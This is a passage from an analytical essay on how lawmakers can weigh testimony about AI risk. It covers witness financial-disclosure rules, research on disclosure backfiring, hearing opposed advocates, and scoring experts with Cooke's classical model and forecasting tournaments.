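Senator Charles Grassley tried to change this in 2010. Jonathan Gruber, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had testified on health care reform while the administration promoting it was paying him more than $400,000. Grassley complained that he had taken Gruber for an unbiased expert. Gruber replied that, as far as he could remember, no member of Congress or staffer had ever asked whether he held government contracts.

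Grassley's proposal, printed in the Congressional Record as *Senate Resolution 665* (2010), would have required every Senate witness to disclose "any arrangement, affiliation, relationship, or substantial financial interest" with an organisation directly related to the hearing. The rule would have applied equally to witnesses Grassley liked, although he had a political reason to discredit Gruber. Grassley was the senior Republican on the Finance Committee, and Gruber was supporting a Democratic president's plan. The proposal went to the Senate's rules committee, and the Senate still had no such requirement in late 2024.

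### Would the rules have revealed an indirect holding?

Altman's interest in OpenAI through Y Combinator is a useful test of disclosure rules because it was real, indirect and easy to leave out. The Senate had no form that would have required him to report it. The House would have required him to declare his position at OpenAI, which was already well known. He would not have had to declare the holding unless he was also a director or adviser of the fund, because investing in a fund is not a fiduciary role.

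The House form would probably have revealed more about Helion, since Altman was on its board when he testified in May 2025. But it would have shown only the board seat, not how much of the company he owned. Grassley's wording covers financial interests directly and would have required a witness to describe the nature of each one, but Altman could have argued that the Y Combinator interest wasn't "substantial", since its size is disputed.

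Criminal law would not have filled the gap. Section 1001 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code punishes deliberate false statements with up to five years in prison, even if the speaker was not under oath. But the Department of Justice notes that, for congressional committees, the statute covers only an "investigation or review", and a defendant might argue that an ordinary hearing on possible legislation is neither.

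Omissions are even harder to prosecute. The Congressional Research Service's *False Statements and Perjury* (2024) explains that concealing a fact is a crime under section 1001 only if the person had a legal duty to disclose it. Perjury, which requires an oath, doesn't cover an answer that is misleading but literally true. A Senate witness who says "I own no shares" without mentioning their stake in a fund that owns some may therefore have committed no crime.

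A disclosure rule is useful beyond the information it collects, because a duty to report indirect interests makes deliberately hiding one much riskier for a witness. A senator can get part of this benefit without a new rule by asking, "Do you have any financial interest in this company, direct or indirect?" A witness with money in a fund that invests in the company could not truthfully say no.

### Advisers who must step aside

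Federal advisers face a much stricter rule than witnesses. *Acts affecting a personal financial interest* (18 U.S.C. § 208) makes it a crime for an executive branch employee to take part personally and substantially in a particular matter in which she knows she has a financial interest. The interests of her spouse and minor children count too. Taking part includes "the rendering of advice", so she can break the law by advising on a matter even if someone else decides it.

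The ban also covers temporary staff known as special government employees. The Federal Labor Relations Authority's *Selected Conflict of Interest Statutes* defines them as people who serve for up to 130 days in any 365-day period, with or without pay. Suppose an AI researcher in this role spends two unpaid weeks advising an agency on whether to approve a model built by a company whose shares she owns. Without an exemption or a waiver, she could be committing a crime, yet she could give the same advice to a Senate committee without disclosing the shares.

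Regulations exempt some interests from the ban, including certain holdings in mutual funds and securities. An agency can also waive the ban for a member of an advisory committee set up under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which governs groups of outsiders who advise the executive branch. The official who appoints her must first review her financial disclosure report. The official must then certify that the need for her services outweighs the potential for a conflict of interest, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Individual Waivers*.

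| Role | What the person must disclose | Are shares covered? | Must she step aside? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate witness | Nothing under a Senate-wide rule | No | No |
| House witness | Federal grants and contracts, foreign government payments, fiduciary roles | No | No |
| Special government employee on an advisory committee | A financial disclosure report, reviewed before any waiver | Yes | Yes, unless exempt or waived |

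Section 208 covers only particular matters, such as a contract or an application, so it might not cover a general discussion of whether AI could escape human control. It applies only to government employees, and an agency might not classify someone as an employee if it invites her to speak openly for an industry. The law also does not cover career or ideological stakes. A campaigner who has spent ten years calling for a halt to AI development could advise on such a halt without breaking this law, if she owned nothing that the decision affected.

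The European Union's AI Act requires the experts on the scientific panel that advises on its enforcement to be independent of AI providers. A developer's chief scientist could give the panel evidence but could not help evaluate it.

Rules can reasonably treat witnesses more leniently than advisers, because an adviser may help to write the decision in private, whereas a witness usually speaks in public and can be contradicted. This is a reason not to make witnesses step aside, but they should still have to disclose their shares so that the lawmakers who question them know what to ask about.

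### When disclosure makes advice worse

Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually every policy on conflicts of interest relies on disclosure. Two of them had already helped show in laboratory experiments that disclosure can backfire.

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) describes an experiment in which advisers helped other people estimate the value of jars of coins. Some advisers earned more if the estimates were high, which gave them a reason to exaggerate. Telling the listeners about this conflict made the advisers exaggerate even more, and the listeners didn't discount the advice as much as they should have.

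The same combination could easily mislead a committee. Suppose a chip maker's executive believes a safety rule would cost his company $100 million a year, but tells a Senate committee $140 million when he doesn't have to disclose his shares in the company. If he does have to disclose them, he may expect senators to discount his figure and say $200 million instead. If the committee then subtracts $40 million, it ends up at $160 million, which is further from the truth than the $140 million it would have believed without the disclosure.

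Cain and his colleagues give two explanations for the extra exaggeration. One is strategic: an adviser who expects listeners to discount his figure raises it to compensate. The other is moral licensing, in which people who have done something honest feel freer to behave badly afterwards. An adviser who has admitted his conflict may feel that the listener has had fair warning. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) tested both mechanisms and reports that each can lead advisers to give more biased advice.

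In Crawford and Sobel's cheap-talk model, the listener corrects exactly for the expert's bias. The people in these experiments did not, and neither did many of Montanari and Nunnari's participants.

Disclosure can also pressure the listener. Sunita Sah and colleagues found in 2013 that people who learned of an adviser's conflict trusted the advice less but often felt more pressure to follow it. A patient whose doctor admits to earning a fee from a treatment may worry that refusing it will look like an accusation. Legislators are probably less exposed to this pressure because they vote weeks later and out of the witness's sight. A staffer who regularly needs technical help from a company's policy team is more like the patient.

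### Reputation, sanctions and honest bias

Unlike the advisers in the earlier coin-jar experiment, witnesses before Congress have reputations to protect and may want to be invited back. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran an experiment in which advisers again told clients about the value of coin jars, but had to worry about their reputations. They still conclude that compulsory disclosure can make the problem worse, and that it may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. Competition is a doubtful safeguard at hearings, since a committee chair may prefer a witness who supports her bill to one with a better record.

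Other experiments have found that disclosure helps. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) note that some researchers expect feedback, sanctions and professional norms to prevent the perverse effects outside the laboratory. They are not persuaded, arguing that the favourable experiments often make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose, so listeners can easily discount the advice. Cain has a career stake in this dispute because he co-authored the paper that reported the original finding, but readers can check the argument against the design of each experiment.

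If Cain and Banker are right, AI testimony is a hard case for disclosure. Many witnesses sincerely believe what they say, and their bias comes from selection or motivated reasoning. A senator who reads that such a witness owns shares, and then finds him obviously honest, may decide that the shares don't matter. The safeguards that might prevent disclosure's perverse effects are also weak here. Feedback on a forecast about 2030 comes too late to restrain a witness at a hearing in 2026, and Congress hardly ever punishes anyone for a bad disclosure form.

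Physicians, however, do react strongly to disclosed funding. Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues found in 2012 that doctors trusted industry-funded drug trials less than other trials even when the methods were equally strong. These doctors seem to have discounted too much, unlike the people in the coin-jar experiment, but the two results are compatible because the groups had different information. The people guessing at coins depended heavily on the adviser's word, which a conflict of interest makes less reliable, while the doctors could see how each trial had been run. Good methods should count the same whoever paid for the trial.

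The doctors may have been reasonable, however. The Cochrane review found that sponsored studies can pass the standard checks for bias and still favour the sponsor more often, so some extra doubt is sensible even when the methods look sound. Lawmakers could misapply this doubt by dismissing a developer's replicable test result because of who ran it, while accepting its executive's forecast with only a small correction.

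### What a useful disclosure contains

Most of the benefit of disclosure comes from knowing whether a witness would gain or lose from alarm about AI. Senators usually know already that a witness works for an AI company, and they can't work out from that alone which way to adjust. In the earlier example, the same warning should raise the regulator's estimate to 14% if the adviser profits from alarm, but to 31% if he would lose money from it.

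Whether a witness stands to gain or lose depends on the bill, so witnesses should say how the rule under discussion would affect their interests. This takes more thought than writing "N/A", and witnesses will sometimes guess wrong. A committee can compare their answers with what their company's lobbyists are asking for.

The size of a stake matters because $50 million in shares is a greater temptation than $5,000. A range would usually be enough, and would spare witnesses from valuing a private company to the dollar. The form should cover money held through funds, trusts and spouses, or it will miss indirect stakes like the one held through Y Combinator. Researchers and campaigners should also name the main private donors to their work.

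The timing of a financial interest also matters, because a witness can sell a stake the day before a hearing or expect to receive one the month after. Public accounts of Altman's Sequoia holding, for example, don't say when he sold it. The House already requires witnesses to disclose government money from the previous 36 months, and its Foreign Affairs Committee also covers payments under negotiation. Applying both periods to private interests would cover unvested shares, promised grants and job offers.

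Who presents the information may also matter. If moral licensing is part of the problem, a witness who begins by frankly disclosing his shares may feel entitled to exaggerate, and may look more trustworthy while doing so. Grassley's resolution would have allowed a committee to have its staff summarise the disclosure forms for members before each hearing. Senators could then have read about the stake and prepared questions, instead of hearing about it from the witness. No experiment has shown that this would work in Congress, but trying it would take little effort.

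### The experts who might stay away

Strict rules may exclude or deter the people who know most. Suppose twenty researchers can judge whether a model could help someone design a virus, and fifteen of them own shares in a developer. A ban on shareholders would leave five, who may also know less about the newest systems. Section 208 provides waivers for this situation, but they take time, and a researcher may not want to publish her finances or sell her shares for a few days of unpaid work.

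This is a strong objection to requiring recusal but a much weaker one to requiring disclosure. Grassley reported in 2010 that the House, which had required disclosure for more than a decade, found that its witnesses were neither overburdened nor discouraged. But that is the House's account of its own rule, and the rule didn't require witnesses to disclose shares, so it can't show how a developer's staff would react to one that did.

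Privacy may be the bigger obstacle for junior employees. An engineer who warns a committee about her employer has more to fear from publicity than a chief executive does, and a public list of her shareholdings would expose her further. The House rule already allows redactions to protect a witness's privacy or security. A committee could let her report the exact amount to its staff in confidence, then publish only that she owns shares in the company and would lose money if lawmakers acted on her warning.

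## Hearing opposed witnesses and weighting them by track record

Even if a committee knows exactly what a witness owns, it has to guess how much this has affected his testimony. It can partly avoid that guess without judging anyone's sincerity. It can invite witnesses with conflicting interests, who have reasons to expose each other's omissions, or give more weight to people whose earlier predictions came true.

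### When rivals fill each other's gaps

In 1986, the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts explained why it helps to hear rival witnesses, using a model in which witnesses can hide evidence but can't fake it. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) explains that a sophisticated decision-maker draws conclusions from what a witness leaves out, while an unsophisticated one learns only what witnesses show her. Hearing rivals helps the unsophisticated one most, because a fact that one witness wants to hide is often one that his opponent wants to show.

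Hearing opposed witnesses works only if both sides have the evidence and the decision-maker can check it. The witnesses' interests must also conflict enough that, whenever she is about to make a mistake, at least one of them would gain by correcting her.

Suppose a committee is considering a bill to require safety tests before any new model's release. A developer that already runs such tests supports the bill because its rivals would have to catch up. A chip maker opposes it because delays would reduce sales. Of four independent tests of a new model, two are alarming, with a likelihood ratio of 3 each, and two are reassuring, with a ratio of one-third each. An academic with no funding from either company ran a fifth test and found the model much less capable than both companies say. That result is also reassuring, with a ratio of one-third, but neither company wants to mention it because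 customers would buy fewer models and fewer chips. The committee starts with a 10% estimate of the probability that the risk is high and takes whatever it sees at face value.

| Who testifies | Results the committee sees | Combined likelihood ratio | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Two alarming | 9 | 50% |
| Chip maker | Two reassuring | 0.11 | 1.2% |
| Both companies | Two alarming, two reassuring | 1 | 10% |
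| Both companies and the academic | Two alarming, three reassuring | 0.33 | 3.6% |
| Both companies, with one reassuring result secret | Two alarming, one reassuring | 3 | 25% |

Either company's testimony alone would badly mislead the committee. Together, they bring the committee's estimate back to 10%, which is what the companies' four results support, though nobody has worked out how biased either company is.

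The academic's result matters because the companies disagree about the bill but agree that AI is powerful. Any hearing where every witness sells AI or its components has this weakness. However, recent experience suggests that companies have exaggerated less than one might expect. Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, and found that most groups had expected too little. Company leaders were too optimistic, but a listener who took their six-month predictions to mean six to 18 months would have done fairly well. Todd had argued in 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, so the finding suits him, although he also rates his own forecasts as too slow.

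In the last row of the table, the developer ran one of the reassuring tests internally, and the chip maker doesn't know about it. The developer wants to cause alarm, so it keeps the test secret and the estimate is too high. If a developer wanted to reassure and hid an alarming test, the estimate would be too low. An outside audit could find a hidden test, but a rival usually can't. The academic has the least reason to hide a result, but also the least money to obtain one, and a company that dislikes her findings can look for another academic. In *Competitive Capture of Public Opinion*, Alonso and Padró i Miquel model two opposed interest groups that each try to capture the sources citizens rely on.

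### Opposed opinions

Opposed witnesses are less useful when they bring only opinions. In the earlier calculations, the audit-firm owner tends to warn and the chip maker's executive tends to reassure. If each does so, their likelihood ratios (1.5 and 0.67) cancel and the regulator's estimate stays at 10%. With the probabilities assumed there, this happens 54% of the time. If both warn, the combined ratio is 6 and her estimate rises to 40%, because the executive has spoken against his interest.

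Krishna and Morgan (1999), in *A Model of Expertise*, extend the cheap-talk model to two experts who know the same facts and speak publicly, one after the other. When both are biased in the same direction, the decision-maker does at least as well by hearing only the less biased one. In one example, both experts want a higher number than she does on a scale from 0 to 1, one by 0.025 and the other by about 0.11. If both speak, one possible outcome is that she learns only which of four ranges contains the best number for her, and the largest range covers 66% of the scale. If only the less biased expert speaks, the four ranges could be 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 wide, and her average squared error would be about 0.008 instead of 0.025.

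By this reasoning, a committee that has heard a moderate supporter of strict rules gains nothing from also hearing a more extreme one. But real witnesses rarely know all the same facts, so the second might still be worth hearing if he has his own data.

Experts with opposite biases can be informative together even when neither would be believable alone. *A model of expertise* (2001) states that consulting both is always beneficial and that a debate with rebuttals can bring out everything they know. A 1999 draft of the paper makes an exception for two extremists, who reveal nothing either separately or together. A committee that seeks balance by inviting one witness who wants to halt all AI development and another who opposes every rule may therefore have chosen the least useful pair.

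The draft also notes that a decision-maker would surely benefit from a second expert if neither expert knew about the other. A committee can't easily keep its witness list secret, but it could collect written answers before announcing who else will testify.

### Why advocates may search harder

In 1999 Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole gave a different argument for advocates, that they may gather more evidence than a neutral investigator. As Beniers and colleagues explain, a decision-maker often can't verify how hard someone searched, so she has to base rewards on the decision itself. A neutral investigator who finds strong evidence on both sides leaves the decision unchanged, as if he had found nothing. Once he has evidence for one side, he therefore has little reason to look for evidence for the other.

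Suppose a thorough search for evidence on either side of a question costs $10,000 and has a 40% chance of finding something. The committee will tighten or loosen the law only if all the evidence found favors one side. An investigator who earns a bonus whenever the law changes has a 40% chance of the bonus if he searches one side. If he searches both, his chance rises only to 48% (2 × 0.4 × 0.6), because the law stays the same if he finds evidence on both sides. The bonus must be at least $125,000 to justify the second search, and the committee would then pay him $60,000 on average.

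Now suppose the committee hires two advocates and pays each one only if the law moves in the direction she argues for. Searching raises each advocate's chance of a bonus from zero to 24% (0.4 × 0.6). A bonus of about $42,000 is enough to make searching worthwhile, and the two searches cost the committee $20,000 on average.

Companies already have such a bonus for winning, since they profit when the law goes their way. The people whom a future model might harm have no comparable budget, and a committee could pay someone to search for evidence on their behalf. The argument is weaker if advocates can conceal what they find, and a reward for winning gives real advocates a reason to do so. Beniers and colleagues rule out concealment in their version.

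Beniers and colleagues also recommend that advocates sometimes search for evidence one at a time. If both search at once and one finds evidence early, the other can at best keep the law unchanged, so she will stop searching unless someone pays her for that outcome too. European governments often prepare budgets in sequence, with spending ministries arguing for more money before the finance ministry looks for cuts. A committee could likewise publish the evidence for a bill and then give opponents a month to answer it, though the decision would take longer.

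### Equal time

If 95 of 100 experts agree and a committee invites one from each side, the hearing makes the experts look evenly divided. In *Special Interests and the Media*, Shapiro (2014) models how rival interests recruit people with credentials to represent them in the press, and applies the model to climate change. Such advocates are easier to find when experts are divided, so their existence is some evidence of disagreement. But a wealthy industry needs only a few, and may find them even when most experts disagree with it.

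AI experts are much more evenly split. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites a survey by the research group AI Impacts in which roughly 40% of respondents put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10%. One witness from each side would represent that split fairly well. The paper also found that the experts least familiar with AI safety were the least concerned about catastrophe. Self-selection could explain this, but the balance of opinion still depends on who counts as an expert.

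Policymakers who choose witnesses fairly must still decide how to combine their answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 participants who disagreed about AI. The concerned group, all specialists in relevant fields, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting events over short periods), put it at 0.12%. A senator who takes the ordinary average of these figures gets 10%, but the geometric mean of the odds, which treats being ten times too high like being ten times too low, gives 1.7%.

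The participants worked together to find questions that could be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates most. A committee could ask opposed witnesses to do the same before a hearing, and check the answers later.

### Cooke's classical model

Weighting witnesses by accuracy requires a way to score them. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft University of Technology, developed the best-known method, called the classical model. An analyst first asks the experts seed questions from their own field. The analyst knows the answers or will soon learn them, but the experts don't know them.

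For each question, an expert gives a low number, a median and a high number. He thinks the answer has a 5% chance of falling below the low number and a 5% chance of exceeding the high one. The three numbers divide the possible answers into four ranges with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. Over 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert should find about one true answer in the lowest range, nine in each of the middle ranges and one in the highest.

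The calibration score measures how well the actual counts fit those probabilities. If s is the share of true answers that fell in a range and p is the probability the expert gave that range, the analyst adds up s × ln(s/p) over the four ranges and multiplies the total by twice the number of questions. The score is the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom would exceed the result. It is 1 for a perfect fit and close to 0 for a very poor one.

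An expert could get a good calibration score by giving enormous ranges, so the model also has an information score, which is higher when his ranges are narrow. The analyst multiplies the two scores, gives no weight to anyone whose calibration is below a cutoff, and scales the remaining products so that they add up to 100%. Here is an example with 20 questions, invented information scores and a cutoff of 0.05:

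| Expert | True answers in each range | Calibration | Information | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 1, 9, 9, 1 | 1.00 | 0.5 | 35% |
| Precise | 2, 8, 8, 2 | 0.62 | 1.5 | 65% |
| Overconfident | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.0001 | 3.0 | 0% |

The precise expert gets the most weight because his answers are more informative, although his calibration is slightly worse than the cautious expert's. The overconfident expert is the most specific of the three, but half the true answers fell outside ranges he was 90% sure contained them. If the cautious expert then puts the chance of an accident at 20% and the precise expert puts it at 5%, the combined estimate is about 10%.

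The analyst never asks who employs the witnesses. An engineer with $5 million in a developer's shares will outweigh an independent professor if she answers the seed questions better. But she might answer those questions honestly, since they don't affect her shares, and then slant her answer to the question that does. The scores would not reveal this, because they measure only how well she answered the seed questions.

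### Why catastrophes supply no seed questions

Nobody can score experts on past AI catastrophes, because there have been none to predict. Waiting doesn't help much either. Suppose one expert puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1% and another at 0.1%. Ten years without one would be 90% likely if the first is right and 99% likely if the second is, a likelihood ratio of only 1.1 in the second expert's favour. If the catastrophe is human extinction, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) makes a similar point about forecasting tournaments, which have slow feedback and lack good proxies for such distant outcomes.

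The obvious substitute is to score people on nearer-term questions about AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends this for deciding whose long-range forecasts deserve more weight. It cites a US intelligence-funded tournament, held from 2011 to 2015, which showed that keeping score can identify forecasters who do much better than others. It is still unclear whether people who are right about next year's models are also right about extinction.

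The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together superforecasters and specialists in various dangers from June to October 2022, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The specialists put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at about 3%, and the superforecasters put it much lower.

When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Specialists and superforecasters had both underestimated AI progress. On four measures of AI ability, specialists had given the progress that occurred an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which specialists had given an 8.6% chance and superforecasters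 2.3%.

Across all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as renewable energy and bioweapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did no better than simply assuming that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation, so a committee might gain more by combining many opinions than by finding the best expert.

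The correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks, including extinction, were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. A committee that weighted these participants by accuracy would therefore have had no good reason to move towards either the worried or the unworried. However, the accuracy scores also covered subjects other than AI, so they don't measure AI knowledge alone, and 38 questions may be too few to detect a weak relationship.

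Specialists' better record on AI progress is still a modest reason to prefer their forecasts of how fast AI will improve. It is a weaker reason to prefer their estimates of extinction risk, which also depends on whether people can control the systems and how societies respond.

### Newer panels

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey of 421 people, most of whom worried about AI. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. They were less accurate about consequences outside the laboratory. They expected three leading developers to reach a combined annualized revenue of $16 billion, but the true figure was $30.4 billion. Only 58% of their stated 80% ranges for revenue contained the true figure.

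Respondents who expected AI to surpass human workers at every task by 2030 predicted test scores about as well as those who expected it later, so near-term accuracy again did not distinguish people with different views of the future. Still, a committee could use such surveys to look up individual witnesses' forecasting records. For example, Ajeya Cotra, who was due to brief senators in September 2026, finished third.

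Some of the survey's questions also show how hard it is to write good seeds. They asked respondents to predict whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of its models' dangers. OpenAI controlled those ratings, and it removed one category, persuasion, before the year was over. A seed used to score witnesses should not have an answer that a witness's employer controls.

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In spring 2026, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year, AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that before the survey closed, METR reported that an Anthropic model had already reached 3.1 hours. Over the previous nine months, superforecasters had raised their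 expectations of AI's impact more than experts had. The two groups' forecasts were now close, so choosing between them would matter less than it did in 2022.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes the panel's ninth survey, which asked about a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population. Regular surveys will show who changes their mind and when, but they can't supply the missing answers. Some questions have no answer independent of the panel's opinion. The question about human-level AI asks when most panelists will agree that it exists, so the responses are predictions about opinion. The institute revised its launch report after readers found an error in how it had framed another question of this kind, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

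The Delphi study of 272 experts could later be used to score the panel's accuracy. Saeri and colleagues caution that its percentages summarise belief and are not calibrated frequencies. But the experts gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030 if nobody took new measures. If those risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the probability of no catastrophe would be only 15% (0.9¹⁸). The risks are surely related, which makes a period without a catastrophe more likely than that. Such a period would still count somewhat against the panel, unless governments and companies had acted in the meantime.

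AI systems may soon do some of this work. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that specialised AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, and that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind. Nobody yet knows how well this skill carries over to unusual questions. A committee that asked Claude about the danger from AI would also be consulting a product made by Anthropic, one of its witnesses.

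### Technical staff and scientific consensus

Both procedures work better if the government employs people who understand the evidence. They could read a developer's secret test results without publishing them, notice when two rivals have left out the same fact, and write seed questions that the witnesses' employers don't control. Congress had its own technical advisers in the Office of Technology Assessment until it stopped funding the office in 1995.

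However, government experts have interests too. *Advice and Competence* (2025) describes civil servants who prefer the status quo, such as an intelligence chief who may avoid gathering information the leader requests about a target because it would distract the agency from its main work. A testing institute that relies on developers' cooperation might similarly avoid a test that could end that cooperation. The economist Robert Dur concludes from a model that a policymaker should prefer her own political adviser to a private consultant if the adviser is not too biased. In the model, competition among such advisers makes them less willing to produce information, so hiring more of them may not help unless they have separate tasks.

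A standing scientific body could correct the false impression that equal time creates. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, argues that researchers have ways to produce and summarise evidence about AI but no established way to agree on what it means for policy. He wants NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, to provide one. More than 16,000 people attended the conference in person in 2024. He suggests starting with a working group, a special track for papers, and debates with surveys before and after. Suitable subjects include which safety tests are reliable and which models a law should cover. The United Nations has since set up a scientific panel on AI, but Bommasani thought its function was still unclear when he wrote.

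His model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose authors reach agreement by discussion instead of voting. Governments edit its summary for policymakers line by line, but scientists can veto changes that misstate the science. Where the authors can't agree, the report uses standard terms for uncertainty and can describe competing views.

NeurIPS depends heavily on AI industry money, and many of its attendees and some of its leaders come from the industry. Bommasani acknowledges this and thinks the conference can manage it much as it handles conflicts in paper reviews. That comparison is too optimistic, because a reviewer with a conflict over one paper can pass it to a colleague, but if a consensus statement could affect every large AI company, there may be too few experts without conflicts.

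Bommasani also reports the criticism that the IPCC's search for consensus may play down extreme possibilities, because scientists can agree most easily on expected outcomes. This criticism would apply strongly to AI, where experts disagree most about extreme risks. NeurIPS could reduce the problem by publishing the full range of estimates alongside any agreed statement.

The proposed surveys could also help show whether an expert's employer predicts his estimate of the risk. The Delphi study included only nine company employees, too few to answer this. With 200, the margin of error calculated earlier would fall from about 15 percentage points to about three, provided the conference published the answers by employer.
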